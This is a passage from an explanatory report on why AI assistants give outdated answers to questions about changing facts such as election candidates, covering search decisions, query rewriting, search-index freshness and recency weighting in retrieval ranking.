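To work out Δ, a model also needs today's date, which it can't learn in training. The spring 2026 version of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a since-updated page on its apps' instructions, explained that the apps gave Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Developers who use the API don't get these instructions and have to supply the date themselves. If a model assumes that its training has just ended, Δ is close to zero and a search never looks worthwhile, however fast the fact changes.

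This might explain some of the mistakes about the year in the ISD test, including the 36 answers in which DeepSeek treated the current election cycle as 2025. ISD tested DeepSeek through an API and doesn't say whether the software it used supplied the date. Of the ordinary English questions the study lists, only one, about Arizona's primary, names a year. But a missing date can't be the whole explanation, because ISD used the same software for Sonnet 4.6, which made this mistake in only three answers.

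The rate of change, λ, is also hard to estimate. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested whether six open models could predict, from a question alone, how soon its answer would change. They compiled 4,031 questions and sorted them into 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never", and the models had to choose the right class. Google's Gemma 3 27B, given a few worked examples in its prompt, did best. It chose the exact class 52 per cent of the time and came within one class 79 per cent of the time.

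Misjudging how often a fact changes by one class may not matter much for search, because an assistant with a year-old memory should look up both a fact that changes weekly and one that changes monthly. A more serious problem is that the rate of change can vary. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. Facts about the status of an election follow a similar pattern around a filing deadline.

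To test this, Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma the same question with two short descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class. Gemma answered correctly about 47 per cent of the time with the first description and 45 per cent with the second, but got both right only 15 per cent of the time. If its two answers were independent, both would be right about 21 per cent of the time. Gemma therefore seems to have often kept the same estimate when the situation called for a different one.

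The study's labels came from a language model, Llama 3.3, which classified each question 13 times. People who checked a sample agreed with its choice of class only 76 per cent of the time. If the 13 answers differed, the researchers counted the question as one whose rate of change varies, although the differences may only reflect the model's uncertainty. The models they tested are also well behind the ones in today's assistants. Newer models may do better, but they face the same difficulty because the wording of a question often doesn't show whether it was asked in an ordinary week or during a sudden change.

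### How the query goes wrong

An assistant that decides to search still has to choose its search terms. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", adding a year the researcher didn't mention. The example is probably old, since the same page refers to models released in 2026, but today that query would favour last year's results.

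Adding the year to a search query can make the results worse, even when the year is correct. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* reports that after the company launched its search tool in 2025, it noticed Claude needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which skewed the results and made its answers worse. Anthropic fixed this by rewriting the tool description that Claude reads, but the article doesn't report how much performance had dropped or recovered. The best page on a voting rule that has applied since 2024 may be from 2024, and a query with "2025" in it could rank that page below a newer one that mentions the rule only in passing.

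A model's outdated assumptions can also shape its search queries. This may be why AI Mode said that the retiring congressman Steny Hoyer had a Republican challenger. The Washington Post doesn't report whether AI Mode searched, or what for, but a query such as "Steny Hoyer opponent 2026" would have presupposed that he was running. A search for the candidates in his district could have shown that he wasn't. Similarly, if a model's outdated information has Olaf Scholz as chancellor, it might search for "Scholz statement on Ukraine" when someone asks about the German chancellor's position. The results could include accurate reports from 2024, which would not show that he had since left office.

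Sometimes the assumption comes from information about the user. If ChatGPT's memory feature is on, it may use saved details when it rewrites a query. OpenAI gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants. If that person has since moved and asks about local candidates, ChatGPT could use the saved location and search for candidates in San Francisco.

A model that searches several times can recover from a poor first query. According to Anthropic's documentation, the usual number is one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for complex research, and developers can set a maximum. A question about who is running for governor seems to ask for a single fact, so the model may stop after one search if the results seem to answer it.

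### Searching by default and supplying the date

The simplest fix is to search for every status fact. The assistant would only need to recognise what kind of question it is, not predict how soon the answer will change. Companies could apply this rule through the system prompt, and OpenAI's older interface already searches for every question. Each search costs about a cent at Anthropic's 2025 price, and it also adds text for the model to process and delays the answer. Some searches would be unnecessary, and a few would lead the model to bad pages, such as the AI-generated voter guides that misled ChatGPT before the midterms.

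The benefit is harder to estimate, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documentation gives a figure for how much accuracy improves when a model searches more readily. In the ISD data, higher spending seems to go with more complete answers, but it doesn't necessarily mean more searching, because the models are priced differently for the same amount of text. GPT-5.5's answers to ordinary questions cost 17.5 cents each on average and 85.7 per cent were complete, compared with 1.7 cents and 51.3 per cent for DeepSeek. De la Fuente and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and response time, the amount of text processed or the average number of citations.

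Supplying the date takes only one short line in the prompt. The closest evidence of a benefit comes from Piryani and colleagues, who added a description of the situation, averaging about 22 words, to each question. When the prompt also included worked examples, Gemma's accuracy at predicting the rate of change rose from 42 to 49 per cent on questions where that rate varies. Most other models improved too, but Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 12 to 5 per cent under the same conditions. The descriptions gave more information than a date would, and the researchers kept only those that had reliably led Llama to the intended class. The experiment also measured predictions about change, not the accuracy of answers, so the effect of a date alone remains unclear.

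A model given the date December 2026 can infer that its memory is old, but it still has to decide to search. If it then adds "2026" to every query, it may repeat the mistake that Anthropic had to correct.

Neither fix would necessarily have helped Perplexity with the Maduro question. If a fraud filter limits the effort spent on a question, the assistant may still search too little to find the news. A rule to search for status facts would have to override that filter, at least long enough to check whether the unlikely event had happened.

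## How new the search index is

Even a well-chosen query can only find pages that the search engine has stored. An index a few weeks behind the web is good enough for a voting rule that changed last year, but not for a candidate list that officials published yesterday. An index can also lack a page entirely, and then waiting may not help.

### From web page to index

There is no central register of web pages, so a search engine has to discover them. Google explains in its guide for site owners that it finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows and by reading sitemaps, which are lists of pages that owners submit. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, then visits some of them. An algorithm determines which sites the crawler visits, how often, and how many pages it takes from each. The crawler slows down when a site's server returns errors. If this happens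 to an election office on results night, its site may get fewer visits while its pages are changing fastest.

After downloading a page, Google runs its JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their content, and analyses the text. It groups pages with similar content, picks one from each group as the main version to show in results, and stores the information in its index. On later visits the crawler looks for changes and Google updates the stored copy. Google doesn't guarantee any of these steps, even for pages that follow its guidelines.

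The grouping could cause trouble for election information because officials often reuse the previous election's page and change little besides the names and dates. If Google grouped both versions together, it might show the older one. The guide doesn't cover this case, so it is unclear how often it happens.

### The indexes behind the assistants

Gemini can search Google's own index. Organisations in regulated fields, including the public sector, can choose a version that searches only part of that index, according to *URL context*, a page in Google Cloud's developer documentation.

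OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT relied on OpenAI's own crawler, Microsoft's Bing and data licensed from publishers, but Search Engine Land reported that it had also used a company called SerpApi to extract results from Google. Peec AI, which sells analytics for AI search, examined the data that ChatGPT's servers sent out between 21 May and 21 July 2026. It found labels for three outside services that collect search results, and counts at least eight outside providers in total. It also found labels for OpenAI's own index, apparently called Labrador, whose news section seems to have separate tiers for the last day, the last seven days and older articles. The labels don't show how much each provider contributes to a typical answer.

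OpenAI is unlikely to stop using outside providers soon. Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index* reports that OpenAI's Nick Turley said the company would need at least five years just to find out whether its own index could answer every query.

*How Perplexity Built Their Search Engine*, from The AI Engineer, reports that Perplexity runs its own crawler and index and also licenses other companies' crawlers. The index reportedly covers hundreds of billions of pages and takes in tens of thousands of updates a second. Mochi Lab's *What Perplexity's Search Architecture Reveals About the Future of the Internet* reports that Perplexity tracks more than 200 billion addresses. At 50,000 updates a second, going through 200 billion pages once would take about 46 days. Perplexity therefore has to choose which pages to refresh first, and refreshing known pages leaves less time for finding new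 ones.

The same model can also use different indexes, depending on which company provides it. Developers can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Microsoft bases its version of the search tool on Bing, while AWS by default answers from a stored snapshot of the web on its own servers. The same model could therefore answer a question about yesterday's news correctly on one service and give an outdated answer on another. An audit that gives only the model's name omits this possible cause of outdated answers.

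The companies disclose little about how old their copies of web pages are. Google says "an algorithmic process" determines when it visits pages, and OpenAI's page on its crawlers lists their names and purposes but no revisit schedule. Outsiders can still estimate how far behind an index is likely to be, because the mathematics of revisiting pages is well established.

### How often a stored copy is current

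The standard model comes from Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, published in 2000. Suppose that a page changes at random, on average λ times a day, and that the crawler revisits it every I days. As in the earlier calculation about when to search, the probability that nothing has changed after t days is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the time between two visits gives the share of time for which the copy is current:

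(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

For a page that changes once a day on average, daily visits give a λI of 1 and a copy that is current about 63 per cent of the time. Weekly visits give a λI of 7 and a copy that is current about 14 per cent of the time. Even daily visits leave the copy out of date for long periods because the page changes at random times. It may change twice on Monday and not at all on Tuesday, and the crawler doesn't pick up a change made just after a visit for almost a day. To keep a copy current 80 per cent of the time, a crawler has to visit more than twice as often as the page changes.

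The formula gives these results for other combinations, counting a month as 30 days:

| The page changes, on average | Daily visits | Weekly visits | Monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 63% | 14% | 3% |
| Once a week | 93% | 63% | 23% |
| Once a month | 98% | 89% | 63% |

To test the model, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. The test provided little evidence about pages that change several times a day, because the crawler visited only once a day, or about pages that change less often than every four months. The web has changed a great deal since then, but *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still describes random changes at a steady average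 rate as the most standard assumption.

Election pages fit this assumption badly. If a candidates page changes twice a year on average and a crawler visits once a month, the formula says the stored copy is current 92 per cent of the time. But if officials publish the final list the day after nominations close, the crawler will arrive an average of 15 days later, and possibly a month later. The stored copy can therefore be out of date in the weeks when voters are most likely to ask who is standing, despite the high average.

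### Why a crawler may neglect the fastest pages

A search engine can make only so many page visits a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting every page equally often keeps the index at least as fresh as visiting pages in proportion to how often they change, and fresher whenever pages change at different rates.

They explain why with an example of a crawler that can make one visit a day, to either a page that changes nine times a day or a page that changes once. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 50% chance that the day's change has already happened, in which case the new copy stays current for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day with a current copy. For the fast page, the expected gain is only 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

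In a larger example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day. The best plan is to visit the first four pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 times a day and never visit the fifth. By the formula, copies are then current 37.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.5 per cent for equal visits and 31.7 per cent for visits in proportion to how often each page changes. The best plan therefore improves on equal visits by less than one percentage point, and it requires never visiting the page that changes most often.

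During a breaking event, that fastest-changing page could be a live blog or a running vote count. However, the result depends on what the search engine is optimised for. The calculation treats every page as equally important and every outdated copy as equally bad, whether it has been outdated for a minute or a month. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimised how long copies had been outdated, the fastest-changing page got the most visits, though only 1.09 a day against 0.84 for the slowest.

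Later versions of the model also include how often people request each page. This favours a national results page that millions of people want to see much more than a county page that changes several times in one week but gets few requests. The rule about fast pages is probably a poor guide to how search engines handle major news, especially if they use separate news tiers like those Peec AI reports.

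### How long new information takes to appear

For major news, the delay is now often less than a day. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all, from that day's BBC reports in six languages, and usually put them to the models within 24 hours of publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, GPT-5 85 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 per cent.

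Guessing and background knowledge explain part of these scores. With search turned off, the models correctly answered 51 to 61 per cent of the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Turning search on added 31 to 46 percentage points, so the models must have found a good deal of same-day news. Accuracy in a one-day test was about 16 points lower when the models had no answer options. The results are still strong evidence that these indexes, or the live pages they lead to, include widely reported news within a day.

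They don't show how long a particular page takes to appear, because a model could find the same fact in any of dozens of outlets. *Confirmed*, a search consultant's test from July 2025, followed a single new page. Google's tool for site owners listed the page as indexed, but neither ChatGPT nor a Google search for its exact address could find it yet. A page can therefore be in an index for some time before anyone can find it. One page isn't enough to establish a typical delay. The page was also new, whereas outdated answers often come from old pages that have changed. Researchers could measure the delay for changed pages by editing a harmless detail on different kinds of pages and asking assistants about it every hour.

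Search indexes were once far slower to add new pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina cite a late-1990s study in which a new page took up to six months to appear in popular search engines.

### Old copies, neglected pages and blocked pages

When an assistant cites an official page but gives an outdated fact, a user can often narrow down the cause by opening the page. If the live page has the new fact, the assistant may have read an old copy. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a case from July in which the author asked Claude to research a new kind of table in the messaging app Slack. Claude cited the right page of Slack's documentation but gave limits that no longer applied. The author thinks Claude's tool returned a cached copy, which it had saved earlier to avoid downloading the page again. That is the most likely explanation,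 although a model can also misread a current page.

A newer copy of a page won't help if the live page is also outdated, and only the site's owner can correct that. Two years after the Swiss election, the ch.ch page still referred to "this year's candidates", so a crawler visiting every hour would have stored the same outdated sentence each time.

In other cases the live page is correct but the assistant never reads it, sometimes because the site owner has blocked the crawler. Owners use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may visit which pages. In September 2026, about 13 per cent of 668,523 sampled websites had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Those rules can allow crawlers as well as block them, so the share of sites that block them must be lower.

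Site owners can easily block the wrong crawler. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search. If a site blocks OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI leaves it out of search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a link to it. Blocking only GPTBot does not have this effect. An official who wants to keep a site out of training data could therefore block OAI-SearchBot by mistake and remove the site from ChatGPT's answers. Correcting the site's robots.txt file takes about 24 hours to have an effect. OpenAI's advice to advertisers warns that security services such as Cloudflare may still stop a crawler that robots.txt allows. De la Fuente and colleagues ask election officials to make sure that search crawlers can reach their pages.

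Copyright disputes have a similar effect. The BBC restricts crawlers and has threatened legal action against AI companies that take its content without permission. Every question in the test by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 per cent. The researchers think the differences may reflect how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions, as well as how good its search is.

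The lack of BBC pages had a limited effect on Claude's accuracy, and it got 90 per cent of the answers right by using other sources. That works when many outlets report the same event, but less well for local news, where the only report may be on a site that blocks crawlers or that the index has never covered. In the same test, the models failed to find relevant pages mainly for local details and for people and places with little wider coverage. They are likely to have the same problem with candidates for a county office.

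Search indexes also seem to cover some languages less well. All six models did worst in Hindi, while scores for French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were close to those for English. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but a model used the figure of 10 to 12 per cent from English sources. Suzgun and colleagues suggest poor indexing of Hindi script as one cause, but they didn't examine the indexes. They also sent all questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

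### Telling search engines about changes

Site owners can tell search engines about changes instead of waiting for the crawler's next visit. A sitemap can list the date each page last changed, and a system called IndexNow lets owners notify participating search engines as soon as they publish an update. This works well for an election office because officials know exactly when they will publish the list of candidates.

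A notice is only a request for a visit, though, and Google doesn't promise to crawl pages just because a sitemap lists them. Notices can also be wrong, since a website's software may report a change when only an advertisement or a page footer is different, or fail to report a real one. Some earlier crawling models relied on these signals being accurate. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* presents evidence that this assumption is too strong and extends the standard model to allow for errors. A search engine using this approach would treat a notice as a reason to visit sooner and would still make some visits without one.

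### Opening the live page

An assistant can also avoid old copies by opening the page when the user asks the question. OpenAI's reasoning models can open pages found in a search and look for text within them. Live access is on by default, but developers can restrict the search tool to saved content.

Other tools that seem to open live pages don't always do so. Google Cloud says that its URL context tool "fetches live versions of web pages", but the tool looks in Google's index first and visits the live page only if the index has no copy. This helps when a page is too new for the index, but if the index has an old copy of a page that has since changed, the tool uses that copy without checking the live version. Google Cloud does warn in its documentation that some information may be stale. Dejan, a search marketing agency, reports that Gemini and Google's AI Mode also read Google's saved copy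 when a user gives them a link, and that they fail if the page isn't in the index. The consumer products may therefore work differently from the developer tool, which visits the live page in that case.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also warns that the tool caches pages, so its results may not be the latest version. Developers can bypass the cache, but Anthropic advises doing this only if the user explicitly asks for fresh content or the source changes rapidly. A page listing candidates changes rapidly for perhaps two weeks every several years, so a model could easily treat a cached copy as good enough. AWS requires a separate permission for live web access. Without it, AWS says, the model answers from the index and cache and reports that it could not reach the web, which at least warns the user.

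Opening pages takes time and costs money. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation about 25,000. Opening five average pages would add about 12,500 tokens, even though the answer might need only one short sentence from one of them.

Assistants also can't read some live pages. Google's tool can't open pages behind a paywall, and Anthropic's doesn't support sites that load their content with JavaScript. If an election office lists its candidates through an interactive search form, Claude may find the page but be unable to read the names.

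The model also needs the page's address. For security reasons, Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that the user has provided or that have appeared in earlier results. Claude may therefore be unable to reach a public page, such as an official list, if it is missing from the index. Users can get around this by giving the assistant a link to the page, which may also get past some blocks. In December 2025, PPC Land reported that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt when ChatGPT opens a page for a user. OpenAI now says that the rules "may not apply" to such visits.

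### Supplying official data directly

For some facts, a company can avoid crawling by getting data directly from an organisation that maintains it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists real-time feeds for sports, weather and finance but none for elections, although OpenAI and Anthropic both have partnerships with Democracy Works for voting information. De la Fuente and colleagues urge developers to work directly with election officials to keep their sources up to date.

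In their test of voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that the two partnerships "did not prevent significant errors". Amazon told them it had designed Alexa to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia for election answers, but Alexa wrongly listed New York senator Chuck Schumer's seat as up for election in 2026.

A partner's feed helps only if it covers the question and the assistant uses it for the answer, so these errors don't mean that the partners' data was wrong. ChatGPT and Claude add a link to a partner's site below many election answers, but the answer itself can still come from an ordinary web search, as ChatGPT's wrong district for Burke County did. For facts that officials publish in a standard form, such as deadlines and certified candidate lists, companies could require the assistant to check the feed first and search the web only for what the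 feed doesn't cover.

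## How ranking favours old or new pages

An indexed page must still rank high enough for the model to read it. A new page's rank depends partly on how much weight the ranking gives to age.

### Similarity scores ignore time

Many retrieval systems rank passages by how close their meaning is to the question. A model converts the question and every stored passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. The system scores each passage by comparing its list with the question's, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between them, and puts the highest scores first. The page's date does not affect the score. "Olaf Scholz is the German chancellor" and "Friedrich Merz is the German chancellor" are about equally close to the question "Who is the German chancellor?", though the first stopped being true in May 2025. Older keyword methods, which count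 shared words, don't use the date either.

*Re3* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 11,972 questions. For each question, the collection held the newest version of a passage and two to four older versions with outdated details. BGE-M3, a widely used embedding model, ranked the newest version first 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 33 per cent for a random pick. The model made little use of the passages' dates, although the researchers had added them to the text.

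A smaller test shows that similarity doesn't necessarily favour old pages either. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) reports the results of five queries, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities", over 4,500 published descriptions of software vulnerabilities. When results were ranked by similarity alone, the newest relevant description came between 50th and 2,173rd. For three of the queries, however, it was closer to the query than most of the other relevant descriptions. It missed the top ten because it was ranked against everything published before it, with no credit for being new.

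Older web pages can have an advantage in ranking when their wording is closer to the user's question. An early explainer headed "Who is running for governor?" matches a voter's question almost word for word, while today's report may be headed "Three more submit nomination papers" and never use the word "running". *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) documents that retrievers that use embeddings tend to prefer passages that are short, match the query early on and repeat its wording, even over passages that contain the answer.

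Links can also favour older pages. Search engines have long treated links from other sites as a sign of quality, and a page published last year has had more time to collect them than one published this morning. The companies that run the searches behind today's assistants don't publish their ranking formulas, so it is unclear how much links count in them.

Putting a date in the query can make a search miss passages that answer the question but give a different date. In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) changed the dates in questions about past facts without changing the right answers. For example, a passage saying that Boris Johnson became British prime minister on 24 July 2019 also answers a question about who was prime minister on 6 May 2021, though the dates differ. In one set of questions, the top passage contained the answer 86 per cent of the time before such changes and 55 per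 cent after, even with a strong re-ranker. All the retrieval methods they tested favoured exact date matches. This may help explain why Claude's results got worse when it added "2025" to its queries.

### Adding age to the score

The classic remedy dates from 2003, when Li and Croft, in *Time-Based Language Models*, gave newer documents a higher starting weight. Their system scored a document by how likely it was to produce the words of the query, multiplied by a prior, which is a weight the document has before anyone searches. Most systems of the time gave every document the same prior. Li and Croft used

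λe^(−λ(T_C − T_D))

where T_D is the month of the document, T_C is the month of the newest document in the collection, and λ sets how fast the weight falls. This is known as a recency prior.

One ranking method gives documents less weight as they age, at a rate set by a parameter λ. It was tuned on 20 queries and tested on another 16, all picked by hand because their relevant documents were mostly recent. Average precision, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top, rose only from 0.158 to 0.164. The best values of λ were 0.01 and 0.02, depending on the version of the system, so a document took roughly six or three years to lose half its weight. A cruder method, sorting the top 500 results by date alone, cut average precision to 0.118.

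Newer systems often add the two parts instead of multiplying them. Grofsky uses the formula

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age/h)

where α is the weight given to similarity, age is in days, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which the recency part falls by half.

Suppose that h is 30 days. An explainer headed "Who is running?" is 300 days old and has a similarity of 0.86, while a report on the final list of candidates is 2 days old and has a similarity of 0.78. The recency part is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, for the explainer and 0.5^(2/30), or about 0.955, for the report. If α is 0.90, the scores are

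explainer: 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.774
report: 0.90 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 0.955 = 0.797

and the report comes first. If α is 0.95, the explainer wins by 0.817 to 0.789. The order changes when α is about 0.92, so a small adjustment that an engineer makes for other reasons could decide which page the model reads. The half-life matters as much:

| α | Half-life | Explainer (300 days old) | Report (2 days old) | Ranks first |
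|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 days | 0.602 | 0.818 | Report |
| 0.90 | 30 days | 0.774 | 0.797 | Report |
| 0.95 | 30 days | 0.817 | 0.789 | Explainer |
| 0.90 | 365 days | 0.831 | 0.802 | Explainer |

With Grofsky's default settings (top row), the newest relevant vulnerability reached the top ten for two of the five queries. Lowering α to 0.3 raised this to three, but the share of the top ten that was relevant fell from 76 to 68 per cent. In another collection, a log of about 850,000 computer logons, the default settings never found the newest event, and Grofsky had to lower both α and the half-life. With so few queries, the exact rates are unreliable, but they suggest that settings tuned for one collection may fail on another. Cao and colleagues also found that the balance matters. With meaning and time weighted equally, their own system put the newest version first 36 per cent of the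 time, slightly less often than similarity alone did.

A recency score also can't help a page that the system has already discarded. To save computing power, many systems select perhaps 50 candidates by similarity and apply slower methods only to those. In Grofsky's test, the newest relevant description was among the top 50 for only one query out of five, so re-ranking those 50 could have succeeded at most once. Scoring every document is easy with 4,500 but hardly practical with billions. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by building the decay into the search itself. It converts embeddings and dates so that a query's nearest neighbours are the documents with the best combined score for similarity and recency, which means recent pages can enter the first selection.

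### Detecting which questions need new pages

No single setting of α and h suits every query. In *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011), Google's Amit Singhal wrote that a tomato sauce recipe can be several years old and still useful, while a week-old football score may be too old. A search engine therefore needs to estimate how fresh the results for each query should be. It could then lower α or shorten h for some queries and leave them unchanged for others.

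Google calls this "query deserves freshness", or QDF. Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times on Google "Tweaking Its Search Engine"* quotes a 2007 newspaper report on how it worked. A mathematical model tried to determine whether a topic was "hot". It checked whether news sites and blogs were actively writing about the topic and examined the billions of searches people made on Google, which Singhal considered an even better signal. Google's Matt Cutts, in *Five things you didn’t know about Google’s search*, thought the newspaper had described the company's work on search quality well. QDF depends on interest rising above its usual level, according to Search Engine Land's *Query Deserves Freshness*.

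In 2011 Google updated its ranking to favour newer pages for three kinds of query: recent events and hot topics, recurring events such as presidential elections, and subjects that change often without making news, such as the best cameras. The update changed at least one result for about 35 per cent of searches, though Google expected an average user to notice a difference in only 6 to 10 per cent.

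The category for recurring events should help with elections, because it doesn't depend on a burst of attention. Someone who searches for "presidential election" probably wants the latest one, and the engine can assume this all year. But the engine has to recognise the event first, which is easier for a presidential election than for a vacancy on a county board.

For small events, a signal based on attention is weak because low counts can easily double by chance. If people search for a county race five times a day on average, chance alone will produce ten or more searches on about 3 per cent of days. An engine that treated every such doubling as news would raise false alarms across thousands of quiet topics, but one that waited for a clearer signal might never detect that the candidates had filed. With an average of 5,000 searches a day, a doubling almost certainly reflects a real rise in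 interest. Google's post gives no separate figures for local topics, and its methods have probably changed greatly since 2011, but any system that counts articles and searches faces this problem.

Interest in a topic can also fade before a user asks about it. When a court struck down Pennsylvania's rule on undated mail ballots in 2025, the news probably caused a burst of articles and searches. When a voter asks about the rule a year later, there are few new articles or searches to make the engine favour recent pages, so those pages compete with years of older pages about the previous rule on similarity alone. This may be one reason every model in the ISD test got the rule wrong at least once, though de la Fuente and colleagues didn't examine the rankings.

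### Matching dates instead of preferring new pages

Some newer methods compare the dates in a page with the time the question is about. MRAG, a system by Zhang and colleagues, first splits a question such as "Who was the UK prime minister as of 6 May 2021?" into its subject and its time constraint. It searches for the subject alone, so that it doesn't retrieve pages merely because they contain the same numbers as the date. It then breaks the best passages into sentences, adds one-sentence summaries written by a language model, and scores each sentence for meaning and for time. The time score comes from fixed rules, under which a date in 2019 can satisfy "as of 2021". MRAG multiplies the two scores to produce the final ranking.

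On one of two question sets, answers from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model matched the reference exactly 49.2 per cent of the time with MRAG and 44.0 per cent with ordinary retrieval. That is a useful gain, but the questions were about the past, stated the period they were about, and drew on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. Most questions about status facts, such as "Who is running for governor?", do not state a period.

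*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of changing election rules. Its system ranks a passage partly by how far the time asked about is from the validity interval of the clause that answers the question. This distance is zero if the time falls within the interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearer end. The system combines the distance with the passage's other dates and its similarity to the question. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) measures distance in much the same way, but from each item's single date to the period asked about.

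Recording the period during which a fact holds can handle cases that a recency prior gets wrong. If a system had recorded when Arizona's temporary signature deadline lapses, it could reject all pages about that deadline, even new ones, when answering a question about a 2028 election.

Nam and colleagues report gains of up to 28.6 per cent on a standard measure of ranking quality. They tested the method on 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. A language model wrote the questions and the documents, and the documents stated their effective dates or periods. Real pages, especially news reports, often omit this information.

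Other systems learn from examples how to balance meaning and time. Cao and colleagues' system, Re3, put the newest version first 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for TempRALM, an earlier method with a recency prior. For weather forecasts, where the right document was the latest forecast for a given place and day, Re3 succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for ranking by similarity alone.

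An assistant that reads several results may not need the newest version of a page to be ranked first. Ranking by similarity alone put the newest version in the top five 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Re3. Similarity alone would therefore suit the assistant better if it could reliably pick out the current version from five pages.

*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that first classifies a question as current, historical or timeless and then chooses a range of dates to match. On 500 questions about facts that change over time, it scored 29.6 per cent. A simple filter that kept only documents within two years of the target date scored 27.0 per cent, and a ranker whose penalty grew gradually with each document's distance in years from that date scored 23.4 per cent. The system's lead over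 the filter could be due to chance. Most of the system's gains came from parts that had little to do with choosing the range of dates, such as a rule that discarded passages about the wrong person.

*TEMPS* (2026), which trains embeddings to represent time as well as meaning, also found a limited benefit. The training improved results with every embedding model tested, but mainly where the passage closest in subject came from the wrong time. It added little where a simple program could already choose the right passage by reading the dates.

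### When the newest page is the wrong one

A stronger preference for new pages also causes errors. With α at 0.90 and a half-life of 30 days, a 2-day-old page needs a similarity of only about 0.755 to beat the 300-day-old page at 0.86. If the older page is an official explanation of Minnesota's current witness rule and the new one is a news story that mentions absentee ballots in passing, the news story would rank first even though the official page is still correct. The formula also gives pages from ten months ago and ten years ago almost the same recency score, near zero.

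Sometimes the older text is right because a new rule doesn't apply to everyone. Nam and colleagues give an example of a university that changes its graduation requirements but lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones. The newest version of the requirements could mislead a student who enrolled in 2020 unless it mentions the exception.

Tests can hide these errors. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a system could succeed by choosing the newest. One of those benchmarks comes from the dataset Cao and colleagues used to test for freshness, so their figures of 60 and 65 per cent come from a test that favoured newer documents.

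Language models that re-rank search results may favour passages with recent dates even when nobody asks for recent ones. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then put a false publication date at the start of each passage, from 1926 for first place to 2025 for last, and ran the ranking again. The average date in the top ten moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. Because the dates were assigned one year apart, the passages in the new top ten had originally ranked about one to five places lower, on average, than those in the old top ten. The largest single move was 95 places.

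These figures probably overstate the preference for new pages. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer on average and the bottom of the list older. Fang and colleagues don't describe a control in which every passage carried the same date, which would have shown how much the added text alone reshuffled the list.

In a second experiment, four open models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025. Llama 3 8B changed its choice 25 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B, the least affected, did so 9 per cent of the time. This experiment also lacked a control. Choosing the newer of two equally relevant passages is often sensible, so the reversals show that dates influence the models but not that the rankings got worse.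 The larger models were generally less affected, and all seven models are now well behind current ones.

*When Old Facts Return* (2026) compared several ways of handling facts that change and found that a re-ranker explicitly instructed to favour recent text could still fail to select the right value.

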